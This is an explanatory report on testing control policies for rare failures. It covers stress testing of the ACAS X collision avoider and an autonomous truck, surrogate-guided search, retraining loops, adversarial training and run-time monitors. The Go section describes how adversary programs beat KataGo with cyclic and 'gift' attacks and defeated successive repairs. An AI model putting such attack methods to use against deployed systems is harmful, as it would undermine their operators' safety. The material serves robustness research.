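The system under test was a prototype of ACAS X, which warns pilots of a possible collision and advises them to climb, descend or hold their course. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied it as a compiled program with a hidden internal state. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search controlled what the simulated pilots did when no advice was active. When advice was active, the search still controlled their turns and speed, but they always obeyed the vertical advice, after a delay of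 five seconds for the first advisory and three seconds for later ones.

The search found a near collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, using 2,000 simulated runs per encounter, and in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters, using 1,000 runs each. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random simulation found no near collisions in the same computing time. The 18% and 25% figures are not collision rates, because the encounters began from positions likely to lead to a near collision and the search then looked for ways to cause one.

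Many of the two-aircraft failures were caused by timing. In one, the system told a pilot to climb, but the aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot reacted, so the climb began from below the other aircraft. Other failures required a pilot to manoeuvre violently against the advice before obeying it, which is very rare in practice.

A three-aircraft failure was more useful to the developers. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three receive conflicting messages. In this example, the system then told all three to follow the same climb rate, so they converged without gaining vertical separation. The example had a probability density of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ for one in which an aircraft was trapped between two others. The developers already knew about the coordination problem and were working on it, so the search had found a real weakness without being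 told where to look.

Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which ACAS X fails and the older system, TCAS, does not. The search runs two simulators on the same seeds and rewards a failure in one and a safe outcome in the other. It covered 2,700 encounters and kept the ten highest-reward runs from each. Of these 27,000 runs, 28 runs from 10 starting situations ended in a near collision with ACAS X only. With the roles reversed, 39 runs from 22 starting situations ended in a near collision with TCAS only. The same approach could compare a retrained policy with its predecessor, although the number of failures a search finds does not measure how often they occur.

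### Diffusion sampling and a commercial truck

Adaptive stress testing looks for one best failure, and tends to find many versions of it. *Diffusion-based failure sampling* tries to learn the whole range of failures. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from examples in small steps, so that it can start from pure noise and generate new examples. Here each example is a complete sequence of disturbances. The method works as follows:

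1. Draw sequences from the disturbance model and run them in the simulator.
2. Score each run by its distance from failure, and keep the least safe ones.
3. Retrain the diffusion model on the sequences that remain.
4. Generate new sequences from it and repeat.

Researchers from Stanford University and the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics compared both methods in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (July 2026). In their simulated scenario, another vehicle merges in front of the truck, and sensor noise shifts where the truck perceives that vehicle to be. The noise follows a bell curve that widens with distance. Its standard deviation along the road is 1 metre plus 2% of the distance, so at 50 metres it is 2 metres.

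Stress testing and diffusion sampling each trained on 1,000 episodes. The diffusion method began with 500 random ones and kept the least safe 30%. The evaluation gave these results:

| | Random simulation | Adaptive stress testing | Diffusion sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Episodes with a collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Average log-probability of the noise | – | −2,870 | −1,491 |
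| Computing cost per collision | – | $0.023 | $0.518 |

Applying the 3/n rule to the random episodes gives 95% confidence that the truck's collision rate in this scenario is below 0.15%. Adaptive stress testing caused collisions with little computation, but they resembled one another (*mode collapse*). It also added noise that the collisions didn't need. The crash required a leftward error, but the learner pushed the error to the right just before impact. The researchers report that diffusion sampling found likelier and more varied collisions. The log-probabilities support the claim about likelihood, but the evidence on variety is weaker because the researchers analysed noise patterns only for the collisions from stress testing.

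That analysis grouped 300 collisions by the shape of their noise and extracted three typical patterns. Replaying the patterns caused collisions in every scenario the researchers tried. Such a pattern is more informative to an engineer than 300 separate crashes because it shows which error matters and when.

Diffusion sampling produced nine collisions in its 300 episodes. The researchers classed four as unavoidable because the truck would have needed to brake harder than its physical limit of 7 metres per second squared. They attributed the other five to the planner. On average, though, the required braking exceeded the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, so the truck might have avoided the "unavoidable" crashes by reacting earlier.

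Torc's planner generates possible paths, chooses among them using a hierarchy of rules, and refines the choice by numerical optimisation, so it is not a learned policy. The study shows that the two searches work on a commercial driving system, but it provides no evidence about learned policies.

### Predicting failures from the training log

Each of these searches runs the simulator for every candidate test, and one run can take tens of seconds. A *surrogate model* learns to predict a test's outcome, so the tester needs to run only the most promising tests. INDAGO (Biagiola and Tonella, 2024) extended the failure predictor of Uesato and colleagues into a full search. Both methods learn from the training log, but INDAGO alters recorded failures step by step to raise their predicted probability of failure, while the earlier method ranks random starts.

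A predictor of this kind goes straight from configuration to outcome and ignores what happened in between. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, use the whole episode. Their surrogate is a *world model*, a network that predicts how a situation will develop step by step. It learns from the observations, actions and rewards in the training log, and it scores a new configuration by imagining the episode:

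1. It converts the configuration into an initial internal state.
2. It predicts the policy's next action, and from that the next internal state.
3. At each step it predicts the probability that the episode ends there, and the probability of failure if it does.
4. It repeats this for several imagined episodes and averages their scores.

The score is the sum of the failure predictions, each weighted by the probability that the episode ends at that step. Suppose the predicted chances of ending at three successive steps, given that the episode reaches each step, are 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and the failure predictions are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. The episode ends at the first step with probability 0.1, at the second with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and at the third with the remaining 0.45. The score is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.9 ≈ 0.79.

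Xu and colleagues tested three trained policies: one that parks a car, one that keeps a simulated humanoid upright, and one that drives round a track from camera images. They first measured how well each surrogate ranked failing configurations above passing ones. On the standard measure for rare events, DreamTest scored 97% higher than the best alternative for parking, 12% higher for the humanoid and 39% higher for driving. It also had the highest average score on five sets of configurations unlike those in the log, such as parking spaces the policy had never used.

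They then allowed each method 50 simulator runs and counted only failures that were not already in the log. The best combinations of surrogate and search gave these averages:

| Task | New failures, best other surrogate | New failures, DreamTest | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 11.2 | 14.5 | 29% |
| Humanoid | 17.6 | 21.5 | 22% |
| Driving | 6.8 | 12.2 | 79% |

The gains for parking and driving were statistically significant, but the humanoid gain could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Random testing found fewer than one failure in 50 runs for parking and driving, and at most four for the humanoid.

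Imagining the episode helped most when the outcome depended on a long interaction. When Xu and colleagues kept the trained network but removed the imagined episodes, the ranking score for driving fell from 0.39 to 0.18. The score for the humanoid barely changed, probably because the initial pose largely decides whether the body falls. The imagined episodes don't need to be accurate in detail. The ranking could still be useful even when the imagined car kept driving after the point where the real one had crashed.

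Every surrogate built on a training log relies on outcomes that may be out of date, because the policy kept changing after they were recorded. When Xu and colleagues reran logged configurations with the finished policies, 2.0% of the outcomes changed for parking, 7.9% for the humanoid and 10.0% for driving.

These percentages understate the problem because most recorded outcomes are passes. For parking, about 118 of the 4,547 rerun episodes (2.6%) had been recorded as failures, and 71 of those now passed, so about 60% of the recorded failures were out of date. The same calculation gives about 59% for the humanoid and 38% for driving.

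The policies' improvement explains only part of this. For driving, 291 passes became failures while 227 failures became passes, and the failure rate rose from 11.5% to 12.8%. The policy may have lost some abilities late in training. Some of the changes may also be run-to-run variation, since each configuration was rerun only once. A surrogate trained on such a log partly predicts the failures of earlier versions of the policy.

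A search that starts from recorded failures can also end up repeating them. On the driving task, a genetic search guided by DreamTest produced about 37 failures in 50 runs, but 33 of them were exact copies of failures in the log. Ranking a fresh pool of 3,000 configurations and running the top 50 found three times as many new failures. The genetic search started from known failures, and the more accurate surrogate may have kept it close to them.

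### Starting where the task is hardest

The Prior Random Testing of Lin and colleagues needs neither a training log nor a reward. A person names the values that make the task hardest. A lunar lander, for example, is harder to control after a strong initial push. The method then spreads its tests out, beginning with the hard values:

1. For each input, find the value farthest from all earlier tests. If those were at 0.3 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the midpoint 0.55 is 0.25 away from both, while 0 is 0.3 away from its nearest neighbour, so the method picks 0.
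2. Take the input with the widest gap and give it a value close to that point.
3. Keep only the earlier tests with a similar value for that input, and repeat for the remaining inputs.

This procedure favours the edges of the test space because a test at an edge has neighbours on only one side. The hardest cases lie at the edges in three of the four tasks. The exception is Mountain Car, in which a weak car must build up speed to climb out of a valley. The hardest start in that task is near the bottom with no speed, so a simple formula moves the edges to the middle.

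Over 20 repetitions, the average number of tests before the first failure was:

| Task | Random testing | Prior Random Testing | Saving | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 492 | 63 | 87% | 2,341 |
| Lunar Lander | 533 | 70 | 87% | 616 |
| Mountain Car | 2,177 | 444 | 80% | 96 |
| Humanoid | 1,261 | 525 | 58% | 1,268 |

The saving was above 50% in every task. MDPFuzz, which uses the reward, did far worse than random testing on Cart Pole, where every passing run gets the same reward. It did best on Mountain Car, where the reward falls with every extra step and so distinguishes slow successes from fast ones. However, its count there seems to leave out 2,000 preparatory runs. The policies failed 56 to 226 times in 100,000 random tests, so these results concern much more common failures than those of the DeepMind humanoid, whose failure rate was one in 110,000.

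The method depends on the person being right about what is hard. For the humanoid, Lin and colleagues name the extreme values of all 47 starting positions and velocities as the hard cases. Each can be extreme in two directions, which gives 2⁴⁷, or about 140 trillion, combinations. That may be why the method saved the least on the humanoid.

Lin and colleagues also found that failures in the test space mostly form connected blocks or occur as isolated points. Prior Random Testing relies on the named hard values to find the blocks and on an even spread of tests to find the points.

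A small calculation suggests that spreading tests evenly helps more when failures form a block than when they are scattered. Suppose that the test space is a square and that failures fill 1/1,024 of its area. If they form one square block, its side is 1/32 of the width of the space, and an evenly spaced grid of 32 × 32 tests is certain to hit it. The same number of random tests would miss it 37% of the time. If the failures are thousands of tiny scattered specks with the same total area, the grid misses them all about as often as random tests do. Even spacing still helps against isolated failures because it leaves no large area untested when the named hard values are wrong.

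The shape of the failure region also affects what to do after finding a failure. If the failure lies inside a block of failures, small changes to the test usually produce more failures, so a local search can map the region. If it is an isolated point, small changes produce passing tests, and how close those tests came to failing may give no warning of the failure nearby.

### What a found failure means

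A failure in a simulator proves that the policy can fail in that simulator under those conditions. How much the failure matters in practice depends first on whether a better controller could have avoided it. Lin and colleagues confirmed that their hardest tests had solutions, and published other policies that pass the tests their policies failed. A search that controls disturbances needs a similar check, because a strong enough disturbance can make any policy fail.

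Which state counts as the failure state depends on how the search produced the failure. If only the starting condition was unusual, and the policy fails from it under ordinary conditions, that start is a failure state. If the search added disturbances throughout the run, the start may be harmless and the failure state may come later in the run. A tester can look for it by replaying the run up to a chosen step and then continuing many times with ordinary random disturbances. The earliest state from which most continuations fail counts as a failure state here.

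The likelihood reported for a failure is only as accurate as the disturbance model. Adaptive stress testing adds up log-probabilities step by step, and in the truck's noise model this treats the errors at different steps as independent. Real sensor errors often persist, and the simulator cannot be used to check whether they are independent. Suppose an error has a standard deviation of 1 metre and an episode has 100 steps. If the errors are independent, the chance that they average 1 metre or more to the left is about 8 × 10⁻²⁴. If a single error lasts for the whole episode, the chance is 16%.

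Even under the right model, the likelihood of one sequence is not the probability of that type of failure. With independent errors, a constant error of 1 metre has about the same probability density as a typical random sequence, because the squared errors add up to about 100 in both cases. But there are far more random-looking sequences than steady ones. This helps explain why 2,000 random runs of the truck produced no collisions, even though the noise in the collisions found by diffusion was about as likely as the noise in ordinary random runs.

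The trucking study avoided modelling a real sensor by treating its simulated noise as the worst that a safety specification would allow. It argues that a sensor that meets the specification should be at least as safe as the simulation suggests, which is reasonable if the specification limits how long errors last as well as how large they are. The study did not test whether the collisions would occur on a real truck.

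A simulator can also overstate how often some failures happen and miss others. The aircraft simulator left out the early traffic alerts that make pilots aware of each other, so sudden manoeuvres into another aircraft's path are even rarer in real flight than in the simulator. It also gave ACAS X perfect sensors, so no search in it could have found a failure caused by sensor noise.

### What an unsuccessful search means

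Adaptive stress testing found no near collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters. For each one, Lee and colleagues say that either no near collision was reachable from that starting point or the search missed it. The success rate was still rising as they allowed more computing time, so the search probably missed near collisions in some of the 82.

A search can also fail because of its settings. In the trucking study, the result depended on the learning rate, which controls how strongly each update changes the stress-testing learner. With the same planner, scenario and noise model, the learner caused collisions in 96% of its training episodes at a learning rate of 0.0003, but in only 3% at 0.001 or 0.00005. With a slightly worse setting, the search might have found no collisions, and a tester who tried only that setting could have concluded that the truck was safe.

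One advantage of random testing is that if it finds no failures, the tester can put an upper bound on the failure rate. A guided search that finds no failures supports such a bound only if the tester can correct for how the search chose its tests.

Corso and colleagues note that a black-box search could need a prohibitive, or even infinite, number of runs to prove that no failure exists. Formal verification can provide such a proof by analyzing a mathematical model of the whole system, but it is difficult to apply to large systems.

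When a search finds no failures in a new policy, a tester can learn more from that result by running the same search, with the same settings, on a policy with known rare failures. If the search misses those, finding none in the new policy is little evidence that none exist. If it finds them, the tester has some reason to think that the new policy lacks failures of that kind, though it may have others that the search could not reach.

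## Does retraining on the failures that were found remove them?

Developers can add the failure states that a search finds to the training set, retrain the policy, and search again, aiming to repeat this until no failures turn up. But the retrained policy may fail from new states, or it may get worse at the ordinary cases that make up most of its work.

Developers who rerun only the old failures will miss any new ones that retraining causes. Suppose a policy fails in 100 of 10,000 test episodes, and retraining fixes 80 of those but breaks 50 of the other 9,900. Rerunning the 100 old failures would show that 80% were fixed, but the overall failure rate would have fallen only from 1% to 0.7%.

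### Retraining guided by a risk score

In July 2026, He and colleagues tested a complete repair loop on five sets of robot tasks:

1. Run the current policy and record which episodes fail.
2. Train a small network on these outcomes to give each scenario a risk score.
3. Collect training scenarios that favour high scores, but leave every scenario some chance of selection.
4. Starting from the original policy, train a *specialist* on the collected scenarios.
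5. In operation, let a *gate* choose between the two policies. The specialist acts if the risk score is above a threshold, and the original policy acts otherwise.

Step 4 uses the importance sampling weights to keep risky scenarios from dominating training. Suppose awkward starts make up 1% of operation and the training set has room for 1,000 starts. Random collection would supply about 10 awkward ones, while guided collection might supply 500. The weights bring awkward starts back to about 1% of each training batch, but the batches draw on 500 different awkward starts instead of 10. The drawback is that the set holds 500 ordinary starts instead of 990.

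Two of the five tests, a four-legged robot on bumpy ground (Go2) and a simulated arm pushed by random forces (ManiSkill), used policies trained by reinforcement learning. The other three used vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models learned by imitating expert demonstrations, so the risk score selected which demonstrations to train on. The failure rates were:

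| Task | Original policy | Retrained on random scenarios | Random retraining plus gate | Guided retraining plus gate | Reduction from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go2 walking | 0.0358% | 0.0357% | 0.0338% | 0.0147% | 59% |
| ManiSkill arm | 5.84% | 3.27% | 3.27% | 2.08% | 64% |
| Real arm, placing a banana | 11.15% | 18.05% | 8.53% | 3.72% | 67% |
| LIBERO benchmark | 1.87% | 1.82% | 1.68% | 1.40% | 25% |
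| RoboTwin benchmark | 14.40% | 20.70% | 14.00% | 13.30% | 8% |

The failure rate fell in every task but never reached zero. On ManiSkill, the first round of guided retraining lowered it from 5.84% to 3.97%, the next eleven rounds to 2.34%, and the last five only to 2.08%.

The final system fixed some failures but introduced others. In matched Go2 episodes, it succeeded in 681 where the original policy had failed, and failed in 335 where the original policy had succeeded. That is about one new failure for every two repairs, though the episodes overrepresent risky terrain. On RoboTwin, there were 19 repairs and 8 new failures in 1,000 episodes, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05).

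Ordinary performance also suffered. Without the gate, the specialists failed more often than the original policies on LIBERO (2.13% against 1.87%) and RoboTwin (16.30% against 14.40%). The RoboTwin gate used the specialist in only 124 of the 1,000 episodes, where it failed 11 fewer times than the original policy. In the other 876 episodes, the specialist would have added 30 failures, since it failed 163 times alone and the combined system failed 133 times.

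ManiSkill gives the clearest evidence for guided retraining itself, because the best gate threshold there was zero, so the specialist always acted. After 12 rounds with the same training settings, the failure rate was 2.34% with guided retraining and 3.36% with random retraining. On Go2, six rounds of guided retraining lowered the failure rate from 0.0358% to 0.0243%. He et al. then lowered the gate's threshold from 0.8 to 0.5, so that the specialist acted more often, and the rate fell to 0.0147% with no further training. Nearly half of the Go2 improvement therefore came from adjusting the gate.

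The comparisons did not give both sides equal budgets, as He and colleagues caution. On Go2, guided retraining ran for six rounds and random retraining for three, with different training settings. The imitation tests matched the number of demonstrations and updates but did not account for training the risk model, which took another 40,000 simulated scenes for LIBERO.

The gates for LIBERO and RoboTwin also read the initial scene directly from the simulator, as 92 numbers for LIBERO and 437 for RoboTwin. A real robot would have to estimate them from its sensors. The gate on the real arm needed only eight coordinates, which software extracted from a camera image. But that test had only 50 trials, with weights so uneven that they were equivalent to about 12 equally weighted trials. The measured advantage over random retraining with a gate was 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0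 to 9.9.

### Rare cases compete with ordinary ones

He and colleagues also studied the loss of ordinary performance in a small classification task. A network had to label points on a plane. The ordinary rule was that points left of a vertical line got one label and points right of it got the other. Ten small regions near the line contained exceptions to the rule. The two training sets each had 100 ordinary examples and 10 exceptional ones, but differed in variety:

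| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regions covered | 10 | 1 |
| Exceptional regions covered | 1 | 10 |
| Accuracy on the nine exceptional regions missing from set A | 45.4% | 77.2% |
| Accuracy on ordinary cases | 92.4% | 70.8% |

Set B included the nine regions that were missing from set A. As He and colleagues point out, the test therefore shows the value of training on a rare case, but not whether a network that has learned some rare cases will handle others.

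Whether set B is worth using depends on how common exceptional cases are and how serious mistakes on them are. Set B raised accuracy by 26.6 points across all ten exceptional regions but lowered ordinary accuracy by 21.6 points. If all mistakes are equally serious, set B is better only if exceptional cases make up more than 45% of operation (21.6/(21.6 + 26.6)). If they make up 1%, a mistake on one would have to be about 80 times as serious as an ordinary mistake.

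The test exaggerates the conflict, because set B covers only one ordinary region and a developer would normally keep more of the old data. But keeping some of it doesn't always solve the problem. Ten percent of the RoboTwin specialist's training data came from the full original set, and the specialist still did worse than the original policy.

### Repeated repair in Go

The board game Go provides the most thorough test of whether repeated repair works. Go programs are far stronger than any human, the rules are exact, and researchers have attacked and repaired the same program, KataGo, several times. KataGo is the strongest Go program with public code. It learned by playing against itself, and it chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. It plays better when it uses more search steps, called visits, per move.

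Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but could not see its weights. It first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The adversary won 99.9% of games this way against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

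The researchers repeated the attack on the repaired version of KataGo and found a different way to beat it. The new adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This *cyclic attack* won 95.7% of games against the repaired KataGo at 4,096 visits, a superhuman setting. It also won 72% of 50 games against the unrepaired version at 10 million visits. The adversary was not good at Go in general and lost to human amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from its games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

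From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games in cyclic positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different cyclic attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

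- *Training on known attack positions.* This was the KataGo developers' own defence, after more than twice as much of this training. The developers also added positions from newer attacks as researchers found them.
- *Repeated rounds of attack and defence.* For nine rounds, KataGo trained against the latest adversary in 18% of its games and against itself in the rest. A new adversary then trained against the result.
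- *A different kind of network.* KataGo's convolutional network builds its view of the board from small patches, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program around a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

All three failed against newly trained adversaries:

| Defence | Attack that beat it | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
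|---|---|---|---|
| Known positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Known positions, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Known positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | Cyclic, with a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack was a new kind of attack, in which KataGo gave away two stones in a position where a rule against repetition stopped it from recapturing. The other attacks were variants of the cyclic attack, and the differences between them barely matter to a human. KataGo learned to beat the variants it was trained on without learning the general idea that a ring of stones can be captured.

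The defences did make attacks harder. Against the December 2023 network, the cyclic attack's win rate dropped from 65% at 4,096 visits to 27% at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research by the institute FAR.AI. After the nine rounds, another adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. That adversary had used less than 5% of the defender's computation, however. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation. Finding new attacks was the bottleneck in the nine rounds and took 18 times as much computation as the defence. They suggest that defending against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust program.

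A later design mixes convolutional and transformer layers. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 24 recorded games by the original cyclic adversary, and the estimated probability of a successful attack fell from 70% to 24%. But recorded games are a fixed attack, and results against fixed attacks have been misleading before. With 512 visits, the pure transformer of Tseng and colleagues lost only 2.5% of games to the original adversary, but it lost 78% to a version retrained against it, even when the transformer used 128 times as many visits.

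*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a network that corrects errors in quantum computers. An attacker succeeded 91.2% of the time before the network was retrained and 16.2% afterwards, but a new attacker, trained from scratch, then found a different weak point. Accuracy on ordinary inputs dipped during retraining but recovered.

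### Natural disturbances do not look for weak points

Retraining that removes only some failures helps less against an opponent than against natural disturbances, because an opponent can seek out the failures that remain. A Go player, for example, can steer every game towards the one position that KataGo misjudges. Suppose natural gusts trigger one kind of failure in a flight controller once in 1,000 flights and another kind once in 100,000. If retraining removes the more common kind, the failure rate in ordinary weather falls about 100-fold, but an opponent who can produce the rarer gust at will can still make the controller fail every time.

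The win rates from Go are therefore a poor guide to how often a repaired controller would fail in service. On Go2, retraining introduced new failures, but the overall failure rate still fell by 59%. The Go results apply more directly if someone might attack the controller, for example by forging its sensor readings. They also matter if conditions change, because a gust that is rare at one site may be common at another.

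In other respects Go is easier to defend than a control task, because its simulator is exact and an attacker can make only legal moves. Tseng and colleagues point out that Go also has no fundamental trade-off between normal and robust performance. A controller often has one, because preparing for strong gusts may mean using more force or moving more slowly in calm air. It may also face disturbances that no policy could survive. Despite Go's advantages, KataGo's repairs did not carry over to close variants, which is a reason to doubt that retraining a controller on a few examples of failure will make it avoid the whole class.

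### Training against an adversary from the start

Developers can also include an adversary in the original training instead of waiting to find failures and repair them. In *robust adversarial reinforcement learning*, one learner trains the policy while another learns to disturb it. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which each gain for the policy is an equal loss for the adversary, and the two take turns training while the other is held fixed. The paper argues that training with random disturbances often takes large amounts of data to produce a robust policy, and that training against an adversary also prepares the policy better for disturbances outside its training.

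The one-number system from the first section shows how this can help. The policy pushed back with −2x, clipped at 0.6. Training on starts up to 0.5 did not reveal that it would fail from 0.6. An adversary now adds a push d of up to 0.3, so that x′ = x + u + d.

- With the clip at 0.6, the strongest outward push gives x′ = x − 0.3 for any x above 0.3. The state runs away from starts between 0.3 and 0.5, which are inside the training range, so training now reveals the fault.
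- To hold a start of 0.5 against this push, the policy needs a clip c with 0.5 − c + 0.3 < 0, so c must be above 0.8.
- Once the adversary is gone, a policy with that clip returns to the target from every state up to at least 0.8, although training never started above 0.5.

If the adversary is too strong, every policy fails and the learner gets little indication of which ones are better. The controller's force cannot exceed 1, so if d can reach 0.5, no policy can bring the state back from 0.5. If d can exceed 1, no policy can hold the state anywhere.

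*Taming the Adversary* (2026) points out that in earlier methods, an unregulated adversary makes it hard for the policy to improve. Its method, CoDRA, scores the adversary by the cost it causes relative to the size of its disturbance, so pushing as hard as possible does not in itself raise its score. Although the adversary could only apply forces, the resulting policies also coped with changes in mass that were absent from training. This benefit varied between tasks, and the method seemed to help most where an unregulated adversary was most disruptive.

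Another way to limit the adversary is to give it only partial control of the policy's actions. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes two versions from earlier work. In one, the adversary's action replaces the policy's with a fixed probability, and in the other, the system carries out a weighted average of the two actions. If the adversary has a 10% weight in the one-number system, the strongest inward push is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8, so the policy can still recover from any start below 0.8. At 50%, the adversary can fully cancel the policy's push, so the policy cannot recover from any start.

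Robustness can also cost ordinary performance. Take the policies u = −kx again, without a clip, and add up x² + u² over time with no discount. In calm conditions the total is

x₀²(1 + k²) / (2(k − 1)),

which is smallest at k ≈ 2.41, where it equals 2.41x₀². Under a constant push d, the state settles at d/(k − 1), or 0.71d for this policy. A policy with k = 5 lets the push move the state only 0.25d, but its calm-weather cost is 3.25x₀², about 35% higher. An adversary that pushes often and hard will move training towards the second policy. If strong pushes are rare in operation, the first may be the better choice.

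Developers could penalise a training adversary for unlikely disturbances, as adaptive stress testing does, so that it spends less effort on far-fetched ones.

A policy that withstands its training adversary may still fail against a new one. After nine rounds of retraining, KataGo beat most of the attackers from those rounds but still lost to new ones. A fairer test is to freeze the policy, train a new adversary against it, and separately measure the policy's failure rate under natural disturbances, including on ordinary cases it used to handle well.

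## Can a running controller recognise a state it cannot handle?

Search and retraining don't remove every failure state, so developers often add a *run-time monitor*, a program that watches the running controller and raises an alarm when the controller's assumptions seem not to hold. A typical monitor computes a score at every step and raises the alarm when the score passes a threshold. Most scores measure how unfamiliar the state is, though a policy can handle some unfamiliar states and fail from some familiar ones.

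### Why a closed loop is harder to monitor than a stream of images

A monitor for an image classifier can check each picture separately, but in a closed loop a fault may show only in how the state responds to an action.

Suppose the actuator in the earlier one-number system, x′ = x + u, fails and delivers only 40% of each commanded push. The policy is still u = −2x clipped at 0.6, trained on states up to 0.5. At x = 0.25 it commands −0.5, as it did in training, and the state is also within the training range. With a working actuator, the state would change at a rate of 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, but it now changes at 0.25 − 0.2 = +0.05. A monitor that predicts the effect of each action could detect the difference and raise an alarm at once.

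A monitor that checks only whether the state is familiar cannot detect the problem until x passes 0.5, about 2.4 units of time later. The faulty actuator can deliver a push of at most 0.4, so no controller can bring the system back once x reaches 0.4, which happens earlier, after about 1.9 units.

### What the common scores measure

The simplest score is the Mahalanobis distance of a state s from the average training state μ,

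z = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ),

where the covariance matrix Σ records how widely each number varied in training and how the numbers varied together. Suppose position and speed both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The state (1, 1) then scores 1.05, while (1, −1) scores 20, although each of its numbers is ordinary on its own. If the training states follow a bell curve, 95% of them score below 5.99, so a threshold there flags (1, −1) and about 5% of normal states. Zhang and colleagues set their thresholds this way, but they measure the distance in the policy network's internal features, with a separate mean and covariance for each action.

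The bell-curve assumption breaks down if training states form separate clusters, such as a lander in flight and a lander at rest. A state halfway between them is close to the mean even if training never visited it. A density score avoids this by placing a small bump K on each of the n training states and adding them up:

z = −log p̂(s), with p̂(s) = (1/n) Σ K(s − sᵢ).

The score is high wherever training states are sparse, including between clusters. But with many state variables, training states are sparse nearly everywhere, and the estimate becomes unreliable.

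A third option is to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses a state s and rebuilds it as ŝ. The score is the reconstruction error, ‖s − ŝ‖². This error tends to be larger for states unlike those in training, but a flexible network can rebuild some unfamiliar states well.

When these scores use one state at a time, they all miss a delay in the sensors, because a reading from ten steps ago is still a normal reading. Detecting a delay takes a score that relates one state to the next. One such score is the disagreement among M models that predict the next state, each trained on a different sample of the data:

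z = (1/M) Σ ‖ŝₘ − s̄‖²,

where s̄ is the average of their predictions. The models tend to disagree where they had little data. But the score never compares the predictions with what happened next. With the weak actuator at x = 0.25, all the models would agree on the same wrong prediction, and the score would stay low.

The *probabilistic ensemble dynamics model* (PEDM), which Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, makes that comparison. Each model draws several possible next states, and the score is the distance from the actual next state to the nearest of them:

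zₜ = min ‖sₜ₊₁ − ŝ‖².

This detects the weak actuator, but it can miss an unfamiliar region where the system still behaves predictably. In the one-number system without any fault, the state 0.7 obeys the same equation as every training state, so an accurate model would predict its motion perfectly while the policy failed to stop it from diverging.

Window features summarise the last several states by their means, spreads and step-to-step changes, and the monitor scores this summary instead of a single state. The monitor can then detect noise, lost readings and persistent errors, but only if the features and window length capture the changes these cause.

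Finally, a cumulative sum (CUSUM) collects small deviations over time. If eₜ is some error measure with a normal average of ν, then

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − ν − k),

where the slack k drains the sum in normal operation. With ν = 1, k = 0.5 and an alarm threshold of 10, a fault that raises the error to 2 adds 0.5 per step and triggers the alarm after 20 steps. A single error of 5 adds only 3.5, which then drains away, so the sum misses brief faults.

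### Eight detectors on a landing task

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared these seven scores in *OOD-RL-Bench*, along with an eighth, Lyapunov divergence, which measures how quickly neighbouring trajectories separate. They used one trained policy for Lunar Lander, a simulated task in which a craft with three engines must land on a pad. They trained the detectors on 30 normal runs, then tested them on nine faults, with 20 runs of up to 500 steps for each fault. The fault began a third of the way through each run, which left at most 334 steps to detect it.

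The main measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen step with a fault scores higher than a randomly chosen clean step. A value of 1 means the score separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

A detector's measured accuracy depends heavily on which clean steps are compared with the faulty ones. Scores drift during a normal run, because a lander near the ground moves differently from one high up. If a tester compares steps after the fault with steps before it, a score that rises with time looks like a good detector. Lyapunov divergence had an AUROC of 0.901 on that comparison, but it also scored 0.812 on runs with no fault when Mittag and colleagues labelled the later part of each run as faulty. They therefore compared each faulty run with a clean run from the same random seed over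 the same time steps, and the AUROC for Lyapunov divergence dropped to 0.539.

On this fairer comparison, the averages over the nine faults were:

| Detector | AUROC | Steps before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (PEDM) | 0.874 | 272 |
| Window features | 0.839 | 49 |
| Density | 0.730 | 163 |
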